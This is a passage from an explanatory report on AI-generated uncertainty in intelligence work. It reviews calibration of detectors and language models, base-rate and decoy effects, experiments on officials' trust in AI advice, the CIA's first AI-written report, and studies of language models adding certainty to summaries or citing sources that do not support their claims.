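| Below 0.80 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 200 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.95–1.00 | 400 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.09, so the scores are nine points too high on average. The briefer's 92% should have been 80%, even if it described only the vehicle.

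A detector with a low calibration error can still be useless. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, software that labels every vehicle "not a launcher" with a score of 0.999 is perfectly calibrated but never finds a launcher. Because the calibration error is an average, it can also hide a large gap in one group, such as the 15-point gap in the second row, and it depends on where the developers draw the boundaries between groups.

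Guo and colleagues found that the more accurate networks of their day were often badly overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older, less accurate five-layer network. They thought the training method was partly responsible but did not claim to have proved it. In training, a network incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the score it gave the right answer. Once it classifies nearly every training picture correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by raising its scores. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 on a correct answer cuts the penalty from about 0.105 to 0.010, whether or not answers scored 0.99 would be right 99% of the time on new pictures.

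The remedy they recommended is temperature scaling, in which developers divide every logit by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest penalty on labelled pictures they kept out of training. A temperature of 1.5 lowers the launcher score from 0.92 to 0.80, as in the last column of the logit table. In the 110-layer network, temperature scaling alone cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. It does not make the detector better at recognising launchers, because the category with the highest logit still comes first.

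These networks are nearly ten years old, so the error figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method's main assumption still matters. Guo and colleagues assumed that the pictures used to set the temperature would be of the same kind, in the same proportions, as the pictures the network processed later. Pictures from a crisis may well be different. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the pictures changed. A detector calibrated on summer photographs may be overconfident about the same garrison under snow.

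### Ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose a better detector flags 95% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles. An agency uses it to search a region with 10,000 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers.

| | Vehicles | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Other vehicles | 9,990 | 2% | 199.8 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 209.3 |

Fewer than 5% of the alerts are real. The statement that the detector "catches 95% of launchers" means that it flags 95% of the launchers it looks at, but a leader may take it to mean that an alert is 95% likely to be a launcher. The leader needs to know how likely an alert is to be real, which depends on how rare launchers are.

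The search is still worthwhile, because an image analyst can examine 209 pictures instead of 10,000. If the analyst makes errors at the same rates as the detector, and their errors are unrelated, about nine launchers and four other vehicles will remain after the second look, raising the share of real alerts to 69%. If the software and the analyst both mistake the same oddly shaped lorries for launchers, the second look will add much less.

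The same detector's alerts would be far more reliable inside the garrison. With 10 launchers among 50 vehicles, it would produce on average 9.5 true alerts and 0.8 false ones, so 92% of its alerts would be real. Developers who had tested it only on such garrisons could fairly give a typical alert a score of 0.92. But the score doesn't take into account how many launchers are in the area, so a lorry on a distant road that looked the same in the picture as one of those vehicles would also get 0.92.

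An enemy can deliberately change the proportion of real launchers by adding decoys. Suppose the brigade's commander adds 30 inflatable launchers to the garrison, and the detector flags them as often as it flags real ones. On average, there would be 28.5 more false alerts, and the share of alerts that come from real launchers would fall from 92% to 24%. The scores on the screen would not change. Software can correct a score for a known proportion of launchers, but in a crisis the analyst doesn't know how many decoys there are. A low score can also mislead, because an enemy who knows what the detector responds to can disguise a real launcher.

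### When a language model gives the number

If an official asks the language model that drafts the written summary how sure it is, the model may write "about 90%". That figure may be unrelated to the detector's score or to any count of past results.

Researchers can still test such statements. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give their confidence in every answer as a percentage. Some questions were practically impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The grade was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right.

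Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score about 0.19. The two best models scored 0.103, the worst scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, though a single volunteer is a weak benchmark.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A forecaster who always says 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, while one who says 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. A model could therefore do badly on this test partly because it got fewer answers right. But a model that guessed every answer could have reported 25% confidence each time, so a score worse than that approach would earn shows overconfidence.

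*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence generally rose with their accuracy but varied too little with the difficulty of the questions. Models without a separate reasoning stage gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers. A figure of 92% looks more like the result of a calculation than 90% does, so it may be more persuasive without being any better founded. Small models can be much worse calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters reported close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

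A model's internal activity can indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated figure to match the signal made it considerably more accurate. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components, and improved calibration by altering those components' activity while the models answered. An agency that runs its own model could use these methods, but one that rents a commercial model usually can't, because it sees only the model's written output.

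### What the score leaves out

Even if the detector's 0.92 were perfectly calibrated for this garrison on this day, it would cover only whether the vehicle was a launcher. Analysts weigh at least five other things when they decide how confident to be. The table matches these to the UK government's three criteria for confidence and to factors in the American guidelines that Friedman and Zeckhauser reproduce in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

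| Left out of the score | Question about the brigade | British criterion | American factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | Is the picture recent, and is it of the right garrison? | Information base | Quality of information |
| Deception | Is the vehicle a decoy? | Information base | Potential for deception |
| Missing evidence | What was under cloud when the satellite passed? | Information base | Gaps in knowledge |
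| Alternative explanations | Is the brigade on exercise, or escaping a flood? | Analytical rigour | Strength of inferences |
| The adversary's intent | Does the commander mean to fire, and could he change his mind? | Complexity and volatility | Strength of inferences |

The British criteria are broad, so the match depends partly on judgement. If an analyst never considered a decoy, the problem is one of rigour as well as information.

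Intent is probably the most dangerous omission, because people can misread what an object is about to do even when a detector has identified it correctly. On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its radar correctly detected an aircraft. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) recounts that officers reported the aircraft was descending to attack, although its transponder indicated a commercial flight. The crew fired two missiles at the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board.

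Leaders can use a statement of confidence well when they receive it separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that it was a military facility. But they could not find the other parts of a weapons programme, such as a plant to process the reactor's fuel, so Hayden told Bush that he had only low confidence that Syria had such a programme. By Hayden's account, Bush replied, "We will not strike the facility," explaining that his policy required an imminent threat and that low confidence made an attack very hard to justify.

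Bush also had time to wait, because the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb. Israel destroyed it later that year. But if Hayden had reported only the near-certainty, he would have left out the reason Bush gave for holding back. This is some of the best evidence that losing a statement of confidence could make military action more likely, although it is one case and comes from a participant's memoir.

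### How readers understand the words

Readers may misunderstand an analyst's confidence even when it is stated. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) gave intelligence-style statements to more than 1,000 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. Both analysts and non-experts consistently confused probability with confidence.

Low confidence should make a reader widen the range of plausible probabilities, but the participants mostly changed their best estimate instead. A leader who does the same will treat a threat judged "likely, with low confidence" as less probable than one judged "likely, with high confidence", when it may be just as probable and worth another satellite pass.

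Adding numbers to verbal probabilities solves part of the problem. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public statements from American intelligence reports and asked what probability range the writers meant. They measured agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of both. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points of 19, or 53%. Average agreement was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range followed the words in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, also found that numbers, with or without words, worked better than words alone.

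Numbers helped readers much less with understanding confidence. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested several ways of presenting probability ranges, including ranges that widened when confidence was low. Readers understood the probabilities better but still misinterpreted the confidence levels. In a later experiment with 510 people, Duke also told them why the analyst was uncertain, and their support for a military operation matched the confidence level more closely.

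Friedman and Zeckhauser found a similar result with a more relevant group, 223 officials at the US National War College. The officials read about decisions such as a hostage rescue, with the chance that the hostages were present set at either 60% or 75%. Instead of a confidence rating, each scenario described how much reliable evidence there was, how far the analysts disagreed, and whether more investigation might change their estimate. Each of these three factors separately affected how the officials judged the decision. People seem to have more trouble with the label "low confidence" than with the ideas behind it. A briefer would do better to say "we have one picture and cannot rule out a decoy" than to give only a rating.

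Machine displays often use colour or line thickness instead of words, but these may be no clearer. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart linking people to an insurgent group. Words, shades of grey or line thickness showed how probable each link was. The participants disagreed about the meaning of the symbols roughly as much as about the meaning of the words. The links came with no instructions, so a good legend might reduce the disagreement.

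These experiments tested statements like those analysts write, and researchers know less about how people interpret a figure produced by a machine. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examined whether senior officials are equipped to judge such material. Dreslin and Baweja wrote in 2025 that it "remains unclear" how analysts interpret uncertainty from AI models, and proposed interviews to find out.

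### The case for trusting the score

Defenders of machine scores can fairly reply that people's statements of certainty are often worse, and that hardly anyone checks them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. In the invented detector test, detections with scores averaging 0.92 were right 80% of the time, a much smaller gap than the officials' at 90%.

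The officials answered quick survey questions, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Analysts who spend weeks on a judgement may do better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found them well calibrated. Where the analysts erred, they were mostly less certain than their record justified. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but warned against comparing its results with other forecasters' results, because those forecasters may have faced harder questions. The same warning applies to comparing an analyst with a vehicle detector.

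The Canadian study shows that agencies can check verbal judgements if they keep records. But Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not actively track their accuracy, so they do not know how good their forecasts are or which way they tend to err. Finding out need not take much effort. In the survey of NATO officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

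Developers can test a detector on thousands of pictures overnight and repeat the test after every change to the software. This is an advantage over an analyst's "moderate confidence", for which there may be no record. The advantage is smaller in the field, where somebody has to find out what each flagged vehicle was and examine a sample of the vehicles the detector did not flag. This is slow when targets are rare. A detector that finds only 80% of launchers would still find all of a group of ten about one time in nine, so one perfect result would not establish that the true rate was 95%.

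Agencies could also test analysts' confidence ratings. If the ratings mean anything, high-confidence judgements should change less than low-confidence ones when new evidence arrives, and a few years of records would be enough to check this. Until agencies collect those records, leaders have a measured score for one narrow question and an analyst's untested opinion on all the others. Agencies therefore have good reason to present both rather than let the score replace the opinion.

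The briefer could have done this in one sentence about the vehicle: "The detector gave this vehicle a score of 0.92 for 'launcher', but in tests on similar garrisons one in five vehicles with scores like that were something else, and we have low confidence that this one is a real launcher because we have a single picture and cannot rule out a decoy." The briefer could then have given the likelihood that the brigade will fire in a separate sentence, in line with ODNI's rule against mixing likelihood with confidence.

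## A British exercise with senior officials

On 24 January 2024, 16 senior British officials discussed how to respond to a threat to an election. Some of their information came from a classifier, software that sorts items into categories, as the vehicle detector does. Researchers had invented the classifier and its results but made both technically plausible. They wanted to learn what officials would need to know before acting on such a system's output.

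Megan Hughes and three colleagues at CETaS ran the exercise for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers and senior officials. Over seven months they also held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other government staff.

### What the officials trusted

The officials questioned the classifier much harder than they normally question other intelligence. None was comfortable relying on a model whose reasoning nobody could follow. They wanted corroboration from sources that a person could interpret, such as secret reports or open sources. A minority also asked how developers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed in the past.

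The officials were more willing to believe AI about what had happened than about why. They would let its output start an investigation or guide the search for more information, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. In the case of the missile brigade, they might accept a detector's finding that a launcher had left its shelter, but they would want other evidence of the commander's intentions. This distinction is sensible, but it would not protect them from every false alarm, because a system can also be wrong about what happened, as NORAD's displays were in 1979 and 1980.

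Technical knowledge varied so widely that officials who understood AI led the conversation and others could not follow parts of it. One of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". When Kennedy asked how Lundahl recognised a missile, Lundahl could point to its length. An official who asks the same question about a classifier may get an answer about training data and error rates. For this reason, the participants regarded the technical expert in the room as essential.

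### When to tell a leader about AI

CETaS would base the decision to mention AI on how much it contributed to the judgement. Mentioning software that only helped to corroborate a source could distract the reader, but the reader should know about the AI if the judgement depends on it being right. Most of those consulted thought a finished assessment would rarely need to say more than that analysts had used AI. The analyst would examine the error rates and allow for them in the usual statements of probability and confidence.

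The argument for telling leaders so little is that they are busy and may misread technical detail. One interviewee feared that describing a tool would lead them to give it too much weight and neglect other sources. Another thought a report had failed if it required "any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". But analysts can apply this rule only if they know how much a judgement depends on AI. The coordinators of the 2002 Iraq estimate did not know how much its judgements depended on the source known as Curveball.

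CETaS also proposes "dimensionality reduction", a way to simplify what analysts know about a model. Analysts start with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combine them into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps them choose the assessment's probability term and write its confidence statement.

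Suppose two classifiers each take four tests of equal size. The first is right 90% of the time on each. The second is right every time on three tests but only 60% of the time on the fourth, which uses data from a crisis. Both are 90% accurate overall. The second should get a lower rating because it is less consistent, but a leader who sees only the rating cannot tell that the classifier is much less accurate in a crisis.

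CETaS proposes writing assessments that anyone can read, with a technical annex available on request. The annex helps only readers who know to ask for it, and most participants in the exercise did not request technical detail. CETaS also proposes short, optional briefings just before major decisions, given by experts from the government's network of scientific advisers. These are more promising because an expert could mention the failed crisis test without being asked.

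CETaS also wants training for analysts and leaders, and formal accreditation of AI systems. Accredited systems would have to meet minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of known biases. Each organisation would then test whether a system suited its problem. Accreditation would need regular renewal because models can get worse over time as new data diverges from their training data. This happened to 91% of the machine-learning models in research that CETaS cites.

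### What Britain has done since

The UK government's first response was noncommittal. In *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, issued the day the findings were published in April 2024, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden promised to "carefully consider" them. His party lost power that July.

CETaS had asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, to write guidance on how to describe uncertainty that comes from AI and when to tell leaders that AI was used. In March 2025 the UK government published its guidance on probability and confidence and, on the same day, the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025). Neither document mentions AI. Under the standards, analysts should record the methods they use and "may" refer to them in the assessment, so an analyst could follow the standards without telling a leader that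 a model had contributed.

Both documents are short and public, so they are weak evidence of what happens inside the agencies, which may have fuller internal guidance, training or accreditation. CETaS could not discuss how far analysts had adopted AI because its study was unclassified.

### How much the exercise can show

Sixteen people are too few to establish how senior officials in general would behave. If 17% of such officials were comfortable, a random sample of 16 who formed their views independently would still have about a 5% chance of being unanimously uncomfortable. The participants sat in one room, where the most technically confident did much of the talking, so their views were probably not independent.

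The exercise also had no control group of similar officials who received the same claims from a human source, so the researchers could not measure how much of the caution was about AI and how much was about thin evidence. The officials knew that researchers were watching, which CETaS warns may have changed their behaviour. When nothing is at stake, officials can easily look responsible by asking for more corroboration.

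The classifier was imaginary, so nobody had a year's experience of seeing it get things right. CETaS expects leaders to demand less assurance as they get used to AI, and suggests that the expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. That could be reasonable if the systems prove reliable in the conditions where leaders use them. But a good record in quiet months is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis, and by the time one comes, leaders may have stopped asking for assurance.

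The study cannot show how officials would respond to a warning of military attack, because its scenario was about an election and it excluded operational and tactical decisions. The officials could ask for more evidence without risking that missiles would land while they waited, whereas the officers who rejected the false warning of November 1979 had only minutes. Someone who refuses to act on AI alone in a seminar may act on it if waiting seems more dangerous. The exercise also did not test whether telling officials more about the classifier made them less likely to escalate.

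### Experiments on following AI advice

In controlled experiments, researchers give randomly chosen people the same information from different sources, so they can separate the effect of AI from the effect of the evidence. In experiments on security decisions, they look for two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on software more than its performance justifies, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice when one should follow it.

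*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal article 2024), an early large study, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

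People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures alone cannot prove that, because they include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The survey also dates from 2022, when few people had used an AI chatbot.

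Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed that advice in switching to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the young members of the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that it was still in testing. This made little difference to how often the young members of the public changed theirs.

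Training or skill may explain the difference. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the difference remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which makes skill a less likely explanation. They could not rule out an effect from the three years between the surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

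The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is probably misleading. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who rightly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

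Aversion appears more clearly in an experiment with soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes tests of 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

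This supports the British finding that officials are warier of AI than of people and want to see the basis for its output. But in the Israeli experiment, detail appears to have made people more willing to act on the software's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is good. That complicates the hope that more information will make leaders more cautious.

Senior officers say their trust in military AI depends on the task. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), officers at two American war colleges rated imaginary systems in October 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.68 for systems that collected intelligence and significantly lower for those that carried out strikes. Average trust was also higher for the most precise systems (0.70) than for moderately precise ones (0.59). These officers are closer in seniority to the British officials than cadets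 are, but they did not have to act on the trust they reported. Lushenko also told them how many civilians died and how much each system contributed to the mission, which nobody knows when deciding whether to trust a warning.

People may behave differently in war than in any of these studies. The Israeli researchers cite reports that operators in Gaza approved targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators' own attitudes to AI mattered less than their orders, since even a sceptical officer has little chance to question a system when required to accept its output.

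The number of recommendations matters too. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. One officer reviewing all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, including any time spent asking where the information came from.

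## The CIA's first machine-written report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency had used an AI system to generate an intelligence report for the first time. This system was real, unlike the classifier that British officials judged in the 2024 exercise. Ellis was speaking in Washington at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security.

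### What Ellis disclosed

Published accounts differ on how much of the work people did. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report produced "without human involvement". Politico called it autonomous, in a story reposted as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* strengthened this to "fully autonomous". But the event host's account, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls the report "AI-assisted", which could describe a text that an analyst planned, corrected and approved. None of these accounts quotes the sentence in which Ellis announced the report.

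It is also unclear what kind of report it was. A blog post about the speech, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits spies. If so, it may have been a raw report rather than a finished assessment. In the example of the missile brigade, software would have turned an officer's notes on the driver into a report for analysts, without judging whether the brigade would fire. Mistakes at that stage could be harder to catch, because analysts would start from the report and might never see the notes.

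The report's date is uncertain. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* implies that the CIA produced it in 2025, while a longer version of the same story, GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), says "recently". The accounts do not give the report's subject, sources or readers, or mention whether anyone checked its accuracy.

Ellis said the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. They would spot trends, test conclusions, help draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In September, Ellis told another conference that the agency was already giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

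He promised that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", but it is unclear from the accounts who approves a draft or what that person has to check. Comparing 20 citations with their sources would take an hour at three minutes each, so an officer managing several AI agents could run short of time as easily as one reviewing AI-suggested targets.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe (2026), promised that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". That approach is sensible when software fails visibly, but if a model deletes the word "possibly" from a judgement that turns out to be right, nobody has any reason to look for the mistake. Outsiders cannot examine the CIA's report, so the best evidence on whether machine-written drafts keep their sources and caveats comes from tests of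 commercial models on public documents.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A model can cite a report that does not exist, or cite a real report that does not support the sentence. Software can easily catch the first error by looking up every report number in the agency's database, but someone has to read the report to catch the second. Suppose a model writes that fuel trucks have joined the launchers and cites the driver's account. The report exists and concerns the right brigade, but the driver never mentioned trucks.

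*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two tests of "deep research" systems, which search many documents and write a cited report. In DRBench, a 2025 test with 100 research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Those results are more than a year old, and newer systems have replaced the ones tested. DRACO, a 2026 test, used 100 tasks based on real requests to the AI search service Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two tests used different tasks and grading methods, so the lower figures do not mean that the systems got worse.

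*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested citations from 14 models in stages. Among the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was only 39–77%. In a draft with 20 citations, that would mean about one broken link and between five and twelve factual errors. A reviewer who clicked on a few links and saw pages on the right subject would probably conclude that the sourcing was sound.

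These models were current in the spring of 2026, and later ones may do better. The tests also used the open web, which is much messier than a database of numbered intelligence reports. But an analyst can show a doubtful web citation to any colleague, while only 20 people may be allowed to read a restricted report. A correct citation would not have helped the British specialist Brian Jones, who could not check the report that supposedly justified the 2002 dossier's wording.

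### Lost qualifiers

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about some patients into a claim about patients in general, put a past finding into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, a treatment that "helped 60% of participants" might become one that "helps patients" or that doctors "should use".

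Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. When the models summarised them without further instructions, the count rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether a summary went further than its source, so some of the added generalisations may have been true.

They also compared models with experts who summarise medical papers for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, but the probability differed by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, the odds would have been 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives a probability of 55%, which is less than three times as high.

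The researchers tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and developers have since released successors to all ten. The exact rates are therefore mostly of historical interest. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

More recently, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models reworded single sentences, some reporting scientific findings and others taken from radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had given lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan, and the model's version presented the disease as the cause. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that expressed noticeably more or less certainty than the original.

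| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, rewritten as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38 | 44 | 26 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 75 | 29 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 (light version) | 60 | 75 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43 | 58 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64 | 69 | 38 | 26 |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The news versions were often the worst because models added phrases such as "scientists have discovered". An editor who asks for a punchier headline for the President's Daily Brief might get a similar result. The models tested were mostly small and cheap, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest systems. But an agency that processes millions of documents may choose small models for much of the work.

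Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had strengthened a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total would have reached 67%, so some sentences seem to be much more likely to be strengthened than others. An intelligence report could easily go through several rewrites, with one model summarising it, another editing the summary for clarity and a third shortening it for a minister.

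No instruction or setting reliably prevents this distortion. Belem and colleagues reduced it with better prompts but did not eliminate it. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count of broad conclusions fell from 31 to 24, but DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87.

The two studies' findings also differ on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest word, which is roughly what temperature 0 does, increased distortion. They measured different things in different models, so an agency would have to test its own models.

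People drop caveats too, as the White Paper on Iraq showed. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly once they reached the media. Language models may now also be removing caveats from texts that people sign. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models spread, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed about as frequent. This fits the idea that models remove caution, but researchers may have changed how they write for other reasons.

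### Evidence, inference and minority views

A draft can keep every citation and still blur what a source saw with what the model concluded. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that he drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A model summarizing the report might write that he drove "evasively". That may be right, but without the details a reader can't judge whether he was just lost or late.

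McMahon, a senior American intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard. It is an early attempt to turn ICD 203 into a test for AI, though it covers only the third tradecraft standard, on separating intelligence from judgement, and the fourth, on analysing alternatives.

For the third standard, McMahon would require the tool to cite documents so that an analyst could recreate its findings. It would also have to mark exact wording from a source and describe behaviour without labelling it unless asked. If it called the driving evasive, it would have to cite a source on what counter-surveillance looks like. Its assumptions would have to stay consistent and change when new facts arrived, such as a later report that someone else was driving. For the fourth standard, the tool would have to offer a plausible alternative explanation and show why it was weaker.

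McMahon suggests a prompt that asks a model to distinguish information, assumptions and judgements, and recommends an experiment with a simple tool and a sample set of documents. He reports no scores, so the paper proposes a test but doesn't show whether any model passes it. A model could also sort its statements under the three headings and still wrongly list "drove evasively" under "information", so a grader would have to compare each entry with the source.

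The closest measurement is Peters and Chin-Yee's category for descriptions that models turned into recommendations, although their main results combine it with other kinds of overgeneralisation. None of these studies measured how often models leave out a minority view, which may be the most serious failure for a leader who needs to know who disagrees.

A minority view can be lost during retrieval. Suppose an agency has 20 relevant reports on the missile brigade, two of which suggest that the launchers left because the garrison flooded. If the software gave the model five of the 20 at random, there would be a 55% chance that it left out both (15/20 × 14/19). Real software ranks reports by how closely they match the question, so an analyst who asks "Is the brigade preparing to fire?" might be even less likely to retrieve a report about flooding.

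A model that receives all 20 reports can still write "reporting indicates that the brigade is preparing to fire", much as the 2002 estimate referred to "most agencies". The sentence accurately describes 18 of the reports, but a leader who reads it will not learn about the flood.

### Before anyone drafts

Some people in the American intelligence agencies worry that AI affects analysis well before the drafting stage. An analyst may ask a model to suggest explanations, organise the evidence or identify the main questions. By the time the analyst writes anything, the model has influenced which possibilities seem worth considering. It can do this again at every later stage. If many analysts use the same model, they may all start from the same conventional explanation.

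An analyst in this position could write every word of the report and still be unable to tell a leader why it didn't mention the flood. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their "sense-making" to a service. An analyst who lets a model frame the question passes some of that work on to the model, perhaps without noticing.

Studies of office workers cited by McMahon provide some evidence for this. AI improved some people's performance, but others relied on it for tasks it did badly, and many let its judgement replace their own. McMahon wants ICD 203 to require analysts to rely on independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning. This would be hard to enforce, because an analyst who has adopted a model's framing may believe it was their own.

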